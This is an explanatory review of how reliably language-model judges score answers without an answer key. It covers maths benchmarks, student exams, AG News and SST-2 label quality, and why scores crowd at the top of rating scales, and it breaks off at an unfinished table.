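*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges on GSM8K without giving them the answer key. Three fairly weak candidates answered 100 problems each, and the judges reasoned step by step before calling each answer correct or incorrect. The paper repeated this with 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The table shows how far judged accuracy exceeded true accuracy for five of the judges.

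| Judge | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +1.0 points | +17.2 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +2.7 points | +11.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +3.7 points | +20.0 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | +5.7 points | +22.1 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | +7.0 points | +15.7 points |

All eleven judges estimated accuracy to within 7 points on GSM8K, but their errors on MMLU-Pro ranged from 11 to 22 points. Any of these judges could give a rough estimate of a weak model's accuracy on GSM8K.

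Gemma's one-point error doesn't make it the best judge, since opposite errors cancel out. On the problems that each judge could solve itself, Gemma had the lowest F1 of the eleven. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right (precision) with the share of right answers accepted (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On those problems, F1 ranged from 96.6% to 98.7%. But even a judge that accepts every answer gets a high F1 when most answers are right. If 85% are right, its F1 is 92%.

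The results on GSM8K may be good because the judges could solve nearly all the problems. The strongest judges failed so few that Lin and colleagues left GSM8K out of their closer analysis of failed questions. Another possible reason is that the candidates gave fewer wrong answers on GSM8K, so a lenient judge had fewer chances to accept one.

A rough calculation suggests that this second reason matters a lot. Suppose 15% of the GSM8K answers and 50% of the MMLU-Pro answers were wrong. These shares are guesses, but one of the three candidates, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 77.9% and 40.4% on the two tests in another study. The median judge overstated accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 16.8 points on MMLU-Pro. If so, it accepted at least 29% of the wrong answers on GSM8K and at least 34% on MMLU-Pro, which would make the judges almost as lenient on the easy test as on the hard one.

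The agreement formula from the previous section implies that a judge that solves 97% of the problems and relies on its own answers can overstate accuracy by at most 3 points, yet eight of the eleven judges overstated it by 4 or more. Some of the smaller judges may have failed to solve more than 3% of the problems. The larger ones probably accepted wrong answers to problems they could solve, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

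On MMLU-Pro, Lin and colleagues tested judges on wrong answers to questions the judges had answered correctly. Even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60%, where 100% would mean catching every wrong answer. Being able to solve a problem helps a judge only if it uses its solution when grading. Putting that solution in the prompt, as Krumdick and colleagues did, encourages this. On GSM8K, where a strong judge solves nearly every problem, including the judge's solution should work almost as well as providing the answer key.

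### Convincing mistakes from better models

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges two solutions to the same problem, without the answer key, and asked whether both were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was. The problems came from GSM8K, AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) and MATH (competition problems). The table shows how often the two best judges chose the right option out of the four.

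| Judge | Pairs of solutions | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | All | 90.1% | 74.5% | 61.2% |
| | Exactly one right | 78.2% | 66.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | All | 89.2% | 72.3% | 62.4% |
| | Exactly one right | 76.9% | 69.2% | 79.6% |

The 90% on GSM8K comes largely from pairs in which both solutions were right, which these judges recognized more than 95% of the time. They did worst when both solutions were wrong. Such pairs are more common on MATH, which would explain why the judges did better there on pairs with exactly one right solution than on all pairs.

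When exactly one of two solutions was right, the judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the right one. Llama 3.1 70B sometimes chose correctly nearly 100% of the time when the better model had written it, but judges often chose correctly less than 20% of the time when the weaker model had. Stephan and colleagues conclude that judges favor better models even when those models are wrong, probably because better models write more convincingly.

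To test this, they predicted the verdicts from style alone, using features such as sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and were right 70% to 75% of the time. This does not show that style caused those verdicts. Good models have a recognizable style and are usually right, so style would also predict many of a perfect judge's verdicts. If one verdict, such as "both right", is very common, always guessing it would also be right much of the time.

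Shared mistakes are another possible explanation. Problems that a weak model gets right and a strong one gets wrong are unusual. They may mislead strong models in particular, and the judge is usually a strong model too. Lu and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong solutions when the candidate's solutions resembled the judge's own, even if the two models came from different families. The study by Stephan and colleagues can't separate this effect from a preference for good writing, and both probably contribute.

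*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on single solutions from newer candidates. Three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) first judged the bare answer, with a little room for working. They then judged it again with the candidate's steps included, but had to reply immediately. The table shows how many wrong GSM8K answers the judges rejected on the second reading, split by whether they had rejected the bare answer.

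| Candidate | Accuracy | Rejected again with steps | Accepted at first, rejected with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4% | 72% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 76% | 60% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2% | 77% | 51% |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 50% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 26% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 43% | 22% |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 36% | 16% |

The judges still rejected about three quarters of the wrong answers they had already caught from the three small candidate models, but they reversed their verdict on at least half of those from the four large ones. They confirmed nearly all the right answers from every candidate, so a high score for a strong model's solution is very little evidence that the solution is right.

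The effect may be smaller than these results suggest. The judges could reason before answering only when they saw the bare answer, so some of the reversals may come from the lack of reasoning rather than from persuasive steps. The large candidates also gave very few wrong answers. Only 2.2% of Qwen3's answers were marked wrong, and because a few GSM8K problems are faulty, some of the answers marked wrong that the judges accepted may be right.

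The pattern is also less regular on harder problems. On MATH-500, the judges caught about 80% of Llama 4 Maverick's wrong answers but less than a third of those from DeepSeek-V3, which was 98.5% accurate.

In a smaller experiment, the same judges marked 40 solutions to MATH-500 problems, half of them wrong. When they saw the steps, they were right 84.8% of the time if they had to answer at once and 90.8% of the time with a short scratchpad. Nineteen undergraduates who marked samples of these solutions were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the steps, so the steps didn't help people find the mistakes either.

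### Marking student work

All these solutions came from language models. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead collected 224 high-school students' exam answers to 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives. Experts had marked the answers with a scheme that awards points for each step, and the judges saw the same scheme and the reference solution. For comparison, language models imitating students wrote another 224 solutions to the same problems, which the experts also marked.

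| Judge | Exact match, students | Exact match, models | Off by 2 or more points, students | Off by 2 or more points, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

The marking scheme does not explain these disagreements. A second person marked 50 of the students' answers, gave 82% of them the same score as the first marker, and never differed by 2 points or more.

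These are poor results for strong judges that had the key. When GPT-5 had the key and was told to check only the final answer, it agreed with the extraction rules of Park and colleagues more than 99% of the time. Deciding how many points a half-finished derivation deserves is harder than comparing two numbers.

Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least 2 points. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how serious an error was. Gemini often gave partial credit for work that followed from a miscalculation, which many teachers do but this marking scheme did not allow. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about logical gaps, such as a missing condition. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layout. Most of the large scoring errors therefore came from Gemini giving too much credit to answers that took roughly the right approach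 but were flawed or incomplete.

All four judges did better on solutions written by language models than on those written by students. Mao and colleagues found that the models' errors were more alike and that a language model could predict the models' next steps more easily. The gap isn't due to the models making fewer errors, since the experts marked 328 passages with errors in the models' work and 278 in the students'. An evaluator who has checked a judge only on model-written solutions should expect it to do worse on people's work.

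### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Son and colleagues used 70 research-level problems, written by university mathematicians, that nearly all models at the time could not solve. In early 2026, more than half of the problems had not been solved by any model tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each problem, the researchers collected nine model-written solutions, four right and five wrong, and checked both the answers and the derivations by hand.

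Four open models each rated every solution 64 times on a scale from 1 to 10, without seeing the answer key. They were prompted to work on the problem first and then assess the solution step by step. The solutions did not explicitly state a final answer, so the models could not simply match numbers.

| Judge | AUROC | Where the scores fell |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | Across the scale |
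| Qwen3-235B | 0.69 | Very close to 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.69 | Across the scale |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.66 | Mostly near 10 |

The two Qwen judges did about as well as the others even though their scores bunched near 10, probably because averaging 64 ratings separates solutions that a single rating would leave tied. A single 9 or 10 from either judge is very weak evidence that a solution is correct.

The average score gap between right and wrong solutions shrank sharply as the problems got harder for the judge, but it remained even on problems that the judge model almost never solved in 64 attempts. This is some evidence that checking can be easier than solving in mathematics, but the advantage is small on the problems the judge rarely solves, where it would be most useful.

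Judges also had trouble with correct solutions written by people. GPT-OSS-120B rated the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of the problems. Many of the experts' solutions are short sketches, and under the prompt, high-level arguments are insufficient unless justified. The judge was therefore partly following instructions, but a correct sketch by an expert could score below a wrong solution with more detail.

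Son and colleagues then examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had rated above its own average but another method had rated low. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need in order to check the solution, and 69% contained incorrect reasoning (many had both flaws). The other method has a model use the solution as a worked example for a related problem with a known answer, which should help if the solution is right. Using this method raised GPT-OSS-120B's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.80, but someone has to supply the related problems.

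These judges are open models from 2025. Stronger judges would solve more of the problems, so the difficulty level at which scores stop being informative will keep rising. The GSM8K results can't show where that level is, because nearly every judge can solve those problems.

Proofs are particularly hard to judge because there is no final number to check. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs written by GPT-OSS for the two hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, although all 48 had a critical error. Adding a correct solution to the prompt didn't help, and neither did taking a majority vote of five verdicts.

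GPT-5 judged 41 of the 48 proofs correctly (85%), but every proof it accepted was wrong. As in the earlier examples, how often an accepted answer is right depends on the share of right answers in the set. If only 5% of the solutions are right, as on a very hard set, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 15% of the wrong ones, about three quarters of the solutions it accepts are wrong.

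## Do scores track accuracy on news and sentiment classification?

On AG News or SST-2, a judge usually has only one word to score, such as "Business" or "positive", rather than a whole solution as on a mathematics problem. A five-point scale is an odd way to rate one word. The sample prompt in the first section covers correctness, completeness and quality, but the answer "Business" can't be incomplete or badly argued. The judge may give right labels a 5 and wrong ones a 1, making the scale binary. Or it may give middle scores to labels that are wrong but understandable, in which case the score measures how plausible the label is.

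There is little direct evidence on which of these happens. *Same Judgement, Different Scores*, Kim and colleagues' comparison of thirteen scales, does not cover news topics or sentiment. The answer therefore rests mostly on how the two benchmarks got their labels and on experiments with similar tasks.

### Two disputed labels

Suppose a story is titled "Chipmaker's profit jumps 12% on phone sales" and its gold label is Business. A candidate that answers Sci/Tech scores 0 on accuracy. A judge that isn't shown the gold label may give the same answer a 4, because Sci/Tech is a fair description of a story about chips and phones, even though Business fits better.

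A few such stories can lift the mean score several points above accuracy. Suppose a candidate labels 100 stories and matches the gold label on 90. The judge gives the matching labels a 5, six arguable labels a 4 and four plainly wrong labels a 1. The mean score is 4.78, or 94.5% after rescaling, while accuracy is 90%. AUROC is still 1 because every matching label scores higher than every other label.

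In another case the gold label is Sci/Tech and the candidate writes "Technology". A program that looks for the exact category name gives it 0, and a judge gives it a 5. The judge is right here, and the program failed to extract the answer correctly. A list of accepted synonyms would fix most such cases. But if the story is about a comet, "Technology" is a poor description, though still closer to Sci/Tech than to the other three categories, so a judge could reasonably accept or reject it.

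Showing the judge the answer key would bring its scores closer to accuracy in the chipmaker case, because the judge would be unlikely to give Sci/Tech a 4 if the key listed Business as the answer. But it would also make the judge repeat any mistakes in the key.

If the candidate explains its choice, the judge has more to rate, but it may rate something other than accuracy. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) gives an example in which two prompts led a model to the same answer to a logic puzzle, "No". The judge had to prefer one response, and it chose the one with the more concise reasoning.

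### Who labeled AG News?

The AG News labels come from a search engine, described in *The Anatomy of a News Search Engine* (Gulli, 2005), that collected stories from about 2,000 online sources. Publishers had already sorted a "relatively large" part of their feeds into categories. Whenever a sorted story arrived, the engine used it to train a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that guesses a category from the words in a text. The classifier then labeled the stories that arrived without a category.

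Gulli calls the engine Velthune, while the dataset description from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, calls it ComeToMyHead. These are almost certainly the same engine, since *Ranking a Stream of News* (Del Corso, Gullí and Romani, 2005) lists the same web address for ComeToMyHead that Gulli lists for Velthune. The counts also fit, as Gulli's count for each of the four AG News categories is within about 2% of the one in *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an early paper to use the benchmark.

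A gold label of Business in AG News means that a publisher put the story in its business feed, or that a classifier from 2004 or 2005 predicted that it belonged there. Gulli doesn't give the classifier's accuracy or the number of stories it labeled. *Text Understanding from Scratch* drew the stories in each category at random, including 30,000 for training. AG News leaves out the body of each article, so a publisher may have chosen the category based on text that neither the candidate nor the judge receives.

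The engine's categories also overlapped. Besides the four that became AG News, it had Top News, Entertainment, Europe and U.S., among others. According to the page *AG corpus of news articles*, the database identified each record by its source, web address and category. It could therefore store the same article twice under different categories, which suggests that Gulli expected some stories to belong in more than one.

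Some of what looks like model error on AG News probably reflects how the publishers sort their stories. In the comparison by Valdes Gonzalez, BERT beat the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3 points when Claude saw no examples, while BERT could learn the publishers' sorting from thousands of them. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) had eleven language models label AG News stories. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the gold label 91.3% of the time, and a majority vote of all eleven did no better. A vote would remove most errors if they were unrelated, so the models must often agree on a label that differs from the gold one. They may be misreading the stories in the same way, or the gold label may be one that few readers would choose.

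### SST-2 labels began as ratings

The SST-2 labels come from human ratings. Socher and colleagues took sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and had three people rate each one on a 25-position slider from very negative to very positive. They averaged the ratings and divided the range into five bands. SST-2, the two-label version, drops the neutral band, merges the two negative bands into one label, and merges the two positive bands into the other.

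An SST-2 gold label is a graded sentiment score with a cut-off applied. A sentence that the three raters found slightly positive gets the same label as a rave, and a sentence near the neutral band might have received a different label, or none, with three other raters. If a judge gives the answer "positive" a 3 on such a sentence, the score may reflect the strength of the sentiment, which the gold label omits.

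### How often are labels wrong or arguable?

Good estimates of the error rates in the original labels of AG News and SST-2 are hard to find. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) compared methods for finding faulty labels, but it created the errors in SST by changing labels at random. For IMDb, a different set of film reviews, it used earlier work in which crowdworkers had confirmed a "non-negligible" number of real errors.

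*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) reports agreement between two people who labeled the topics of 339 news stories in several languages. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was above 0.90 for sport and for weather but averaged only 0.43 for economy, business and finance. The language model also had trouble with that category. This topic scheme has more categories than AG News, and so more ways to disagree, but the results suggest that arguable labels in AG News will be rare in Sports and fairly common around Business, for example on a story about a chipmaker's profits.

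Sentiment can be just as unclear when the labels are loosely defined. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts. They agreed with each other, and with the model, between 70% and 80% of the time. They saw the model's labels before correcting them, which probably raised their agreement with it. But they also had to consider a list of emotions with no definitions, which is harder than choosing between positive and negative.

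In many disagreements between a language model and human reviewers, neither is clearly wrong. For *Political DEBATE* (2024), researchers reviewed 400 labels that GPT-4o had given to political texts and agreed with 92.5% of them. They counted only 14 of the other 30 as incorrect.

### Is the judge wrong, or the label?

When a judge accepts an answer that differs from the gold label, someone has to read the item to find out why. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) has a procedure that suits this. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and five crowdworkers looked at each item and said whether the recorded label fitted, the algorithm's alternative fitted, both did, or neither did. With the candidate's answer as the alternative, the four outcomes can be read like this:

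| Which label fits the text? | If the judge accepted the candidate's answer |
|---|---|
| Only the gold label | The judge made a mistake |
| Only the candidate's answer | The gold label is wrong |
| Both | Both are defensible, and the benchmark allows only one |
| Neither | The judge made a mistake, and the gold label is wrong too |

The chipmaker story belongs in the third row. Changing its gold label from Business to Sci/Tech wouldn't help, because Sci/Tech would be just as arguable.

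The result also depends on which answers the checkers can choose from. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) repeated this kind of check on film and product reviews and let workers answer that a review was neutral or off-topic. Without those options, workers have to call a mixed review positive or negative, and the check may count an unclear review as a label error.

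An evaluator who reads only the disagreements will miss a sports story whose gold label is Business if the candidate and the judge also chose Business. To estimate the error rate of the gold labels, the evaluator needs to check a random sample of all the items.

### Judges that rate the sentiment of sentences

Vaugrante and Hagendorff, whose yes-or-no verdicts on Humanity's Last Exam appeared earlier, also tested how well language models rate sentiment. The models rated sentences rather than candidates' answers.

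Grok 4.1 wrote 600 sentences of varying sentiment, and ten people rated each from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Their ratings agreed well, with an alpha of 0.86. Vaugrante and Hagendorff set aside 99 sentences for examples in the prompts and used the other 501 for testing. They combined ten models, three prompts and four scales into 120 judge designs, and each design rated every sentence. After converting all the ratings to the 1-to-7 scale, the researchers compared the judges' ratings with the average human rating. They also compared the judges with VADER and TextBlob, two older programs that score sentiment from word lists and rules.

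| | Average bias, ignoring its direction | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 judge designs | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| VADER | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| TextBlob | 0.02 | 1.46 |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between a judge's rating of a sentence and the human average. It is small, at 0.37 of a point on a seven-point scale. TextBlob has the smallest bias of the three because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out, but its ratings typically differ from the human average by almost a point and a half.

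The judges did slightly better on a finer scale. Their error was 0.41 when they rated in whole numbers from 1 to 7 and 0.33 when they rated from 0 to 100. Rounding explains some of that difference. The average of ten people's ratings can fall anywhere between two whole numbers, so if these averages are spread evenly, even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers would be off by a quarter of a point on average.

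No model was consistently the best, and five each came first in at least one of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three on the seven-point scales but eighth to tenth on the 0-to-100 scale. Averaging the scores of three judges that used different models reduced the deviation from the human ratings by 37%.

The same judges were less accurate on toxicity, where their mean absolute error rose to 0.61 and the human raters also agreed less (an alpha of 0.68). On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale.

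These results make it likely that a current model can tell positive sentences from negative ones on SST-2, especially since the benchmark leaves out neutral sentences. An error of 0.37 matters little for a sentence that people rate 6.5, but it could put a sentence they rate 4.2 on the wrong side of the midpoint. Film reviews also probably contain more irony than the sentences Grok generated at set levels of sentiment, so the error on reviews could be larger.

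The experiment tests only how the model reads a sentence, so it doesn't establish that the model would give useful scores to a candidate's labels. To score a label, the model must also compare its reading with a word such as "positive" and decide what a 3 or a 4 means for a one-word answer.

### When several ratings are defensible

If two labels fit a text, agreement with a single gold label can be a misleading way to compare judges. Suppose 100 stories fit both Business and Sci/Tech, and the publishers filed all of them under Business. A judge that always chooses Business when both fit will agree with every gold label, while one that understands the stories equally well but always chooses Sci/Tech will agree with none.

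Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They distinguish a forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, from a response set, where the rater ticks every reasonable option. For the chipmaker story, a rater might pick Business in a forced choice but tick both Business and Sci/Tech in a response set. They prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices alone can't show how many raters would have ticked both unless one of the options means "both". A yes-or-no question, for example, needs a "maybe" option for people who find both answers reasonable.

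Guerdan and colleagues tested the consequences on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with human toxicity ratings. The available ratings combine "not toxic" and "hard to say", so some of the raters in that combined group might also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. They didn't know how many, so they tried a range of assumptions. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label. The table shows how often two of their five judges made the same decision as the human raters.

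| Raters in the combined group who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first in every row on the usual test, agreement with the majority's forced choice, because the forced choices never change. In the last two rows, however, Mistral Small matches the human decisions far more often. At 30%, choosing Claude over Mistral Small gives about a third fewer matching decisions, consistent with the 34% the abstract reports.

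Mistral Small may not be a good judge at all, though. Its results are what one would expect from a judge that calls almost every comment toxic, since it does badly when few comments count as toxic and perfectly when they all do. The choice of judge depended on an assumption that the ratings couldn't confirm or rule out. Guerdan and colleagues later published this work as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

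Nobody seems to have repeated this on AG News, but the fix would be simple. An evaluator could have a few people tick every category that fits each story in a small sample, and have the judge do the same. Two judges that differ only in which of two good labels they rank first would then get the same score, and a judge that accepts Sports for the chipmaker story would still lose points.

### Judges and gold labels side by side

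The study closest to a direct comparison is *Fact or Fiction?* (2024), which uses political statements and yes-or-no agreement. Language models labeled the statements for political factuality. Two judges assessed the labels, and the researchers also compared them with gold data from twelve volunteers.

| Candidate | Judged by GPT-4o-mini | Judged by Llama 3.1 70B | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
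| Llama 3 8B, five examples | 76.4% | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.2% | 71.4% | 81.4% |

Both judges scored both candidates 7 to 11 points below their accuracy. Judges often score worked solutions too high, perhaps because those contain arguments that can raise the score, while a bare label does not. For the first candidate, GPT-4o-mini must have rejected at least one in eight of the labels that matched the gold data. In some of those cases the volunteers' label may itself have been arguable, which is plausible for political claims.

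Both judges ranked the two candidates correctly, but the gap between the candidates' scores was 2.2 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 8.2 with Llama 3.1 70B, compared with a true gap of 5.8. The Llama judge may favor the Llama candidate, but two candidates are too few to tell.

For AG News and SST-2, the best available estimate is inferred from the judge's own accuracy. Under the agreement formula from earlier, judged accuracy can't differ from true accuracy by more than the judge's error rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few examples in its prompt, that limit would be 5.5 points in either direction on SST-2 and 9.4 on AG News. A judge with those error rates could spot a candidate with 70% accuracy but couldn't reliably separate good candidates, since the results in Valdes Gonzalez's table lie within 8 points of one another on each test. Giving a 4 to arguable labels would add further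 error, which nobody has measured on either benchmark.

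## Why do scores pile up at the top of the scale?

A judge that gives most answers a 5 makes little use of the rest of the scale to separate right answers from wrong ones. Earlier examples include *Same Judgement, Different Scores*, where 78.9% of answers got the top mark, and the two Qwen judges that gave ratings near 10 on research-level mathematics. Some of these high scores are deserved. If a candidate gets 95% of GSM8K problems right, a perfect judge would give the top mark to 95% of its answers. High scores become a problem when wrong answers get the top mark too.

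### What crowding costs

Suppose a judge gives a 5 to every right answer and to 60% of wrong answers, and gives the remaining wrong answers a 3. Each right answer then ties with 60% of the wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.70. The mean scores look like this:

| Candidate's accuracy | Mean score | Rescaled mean |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.76 | 94% |
| 90% | 4.92 | 98% |
| 95% | 4.96 | 99% |

The two better candidates are 5 points apart in accuracy but only 0.04 apart in mean score. The mean scores separate them less well than accuracy does because of the ties, not because the gap is small. If the judge gave every wrong answer exactly 4.2, neither mean would change, but the means would separate the candidates as well as accuracy does, because chance variation would shrink along with the gap. If each candidate answers its own random set of 500 questions, the gap in accuracy is 3.0 times its standard error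 (the typical size of chance variation), but the gap in mean score is only 1.9 times its standard error. Separating the candidates equally well by mean score would take about 2.6 times as many questions.

### Ties and unstable ratings in twelve judges

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how scores crowd together when judges have no answer key. It used 5,000 prompts from a dataset that pairs a preferred response with a rejected one for each prompt. Twelve judges rated the responses on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, ten times each, with some randomness in the output.

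The ratings were unstable. Even the steadiest judges gave their most common rating for a given response only 70% to 80% of the time, and some smaller judges did so 40% to 50% of the time. The ratings were also high, with preferred responses often scoring above 8 out of 10. Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

The next table shows how often three of the judges scored the preferred response higher, the same or lower. GPT-4 had supplied the preferences.

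| Judge | Scale | Higher | Tie | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1 to 5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| | 1 to 10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A longer scale breaks ties, but this helps only if the judge has some basis for breaking them. Llama's ties fell by 15 points, and about 11 of those points became correct judgments. InternLM's ties fell by 35 points, but the judgments that replaced them were split almost evenly between right and wrong, about what random choice would produce.

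These preferences concern general quality. Two responses to one prompt may both be correct, so some of the ties may be fair.

### Prompts that ask for quality

When a prompt asks about quality as well as correctness, a wrong answer can still earn marks for quality. The evidence that this makes scores pile up is mostly indirect. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores*, the judge's average rating was much higher on the open-ended requests of Arena-Hard than on AIME problems, but the judge had an answer key only for AIME, which could also explain the gap. A cleaner test would have one judge rate the same answers without a key, first for correctness alone and then for quality.

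People as well as models tend to give high ratings when they judge overall quality. Girrbach and colleagues use seven sets of human and GPT-4 ratings as references. All seven average above 3 out of 5, and one averages 4.15.

### Long and fluent answers

Response length explains less of this pattern than people often assume, because judges differ in whether they favor longer responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses with padded versions of them. Three of its five judges favored the longer version, Claude slightly favored the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the paper compared complete responses with truncated ones, all five judges usually made the correct choice and preferred the complete response.

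On GSM8K, reward models, which are trained to score responses, can be less likely to pick a correct solution when it is long. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. AllenAI-Llama-8B picked the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was the concise one and 56.2% when it was the wordy one. Three others showed the same pattern more weakly. DeBERTa, an older model, showed a strong opposite pattern, picking the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was the concise one and 83.7% when it was the wordy one. Longer answers therefore do not always score higher, although prompted judges may behave differently from reward models.

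Fluency is harder to separate from correctness, because models that write well are usually also right. The results from Stephan and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with fluency affecting scores but don't prove that it does. Length and fluency can't affect scores much on AG News or SST-2 if the candidate's whole answer is one word.

### Acceptance when in doubt

When a judge is uncertain, it may give a moderately good score. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models rate how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Across two test sets, the models rated 45% to 67% of passages higher than human assessors did and 5% to 12% lower. They often gave irrelevant passages a 1 or a 2, but rarely a 3.

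Part of this imbalance is unavoidable, because a passage that people rated 0 can't receive a lower score. Still, reluctance to use the bottom of the scale would explain why wrong answers often score 3 or 4. Crowding at the top is common but not universal. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines how judges in clinical scoring avoid both extremes and favor the middle of the scale.

### A liking for certain numbers

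Some models also produce certain numbers more readily than others, whatever they are rating. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, traced part of this to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They compared four small open models before and after that training. When the trained versions rated translations from 0 to 9, their scores clustered around 8 for several language pairs, even though the human scores for those pairs had quite different distributions. More sharply peaked scores tended to correlate less with human ratings, but the trained versions were still usually better judges than the raw models.

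*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar tendency in a judge that favored a score of 4 and mostly continued to do so when the order of the rubric changed.

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026, *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*) looked for such habits by asking five small models for random numbers. Llama and Prometheus favored the highest number, Gemma favored both ends, and Qwen and Mistral favored 1. They then measured each model's habit again with the rating task in the prompt, and adjusted the model's ratings to offset it. On sentence similarity, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.62 to 0.72, mainly because Llama's rose from 0.07 to 0.47.

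The adjustment hardly helped when the judges rated the helpfulness of model responses, the closest of their four tasks to judging a candidate. Most of the judges gave most responses a 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, but the random-number test had shown little bias toward 3, so something else must have caused the scores to pile up there.

Another test reverses the scale, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. A judge that follows the descriptions should flip its numbers and reach the same verdicts. Kim, Kim and colleagues tried this with seven judges on five benchmarks in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026). GPT-4o-mini repeated its scores for news summaries 90% of the time under the normal scale, but only 65% of its scores matched after the reversal. In 30 of the 35 judge-benchmark pairs, reversing the scale reduced agreement by more than 2 points beyond the judge's ordinary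 inconsistency.

The effect was generally smallest on JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct. Averaging the scores from both directions raised the accuracy of the four open judges there by 1.5 to 2.9 points, though some of that gain probably comes from fewer ties.

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) also found that the task matters. Five models rated texts on 16 scales, and the researchers divided each scale into three equal bands. Changing one feature of the scale moved 8% to 10% of film reviews into a different sentiment band and 29% to 40% of online comments into a different toxicity band. Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

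Judges that answer only yes or no also accept too many wrong answers, as earlier sections described, even though they give no numeric scores. A bias toward certain numbers is therefore probably a minor cause of high scores on benchmarks with gold labels. Leniency toward doubtful answers and prompts that reward other qualities besides correctness are more likely causes.

### Reading the probabilities behind a rating

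Before a language model prints a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including each number on the scale. A printed 5 hides whether the model was nearly certain of it or almost chose a 4. Girrbach and colleagues tested three ways to use this hidden information. The simplest is a weighted score:

weighted score = sum of k × P(k)

Here k is each number on the scale and P(k) is the probability that the judge gives it. The probabilities should add up to 1. Two invented answers that both get a printed 5 can then have different scores:

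| | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
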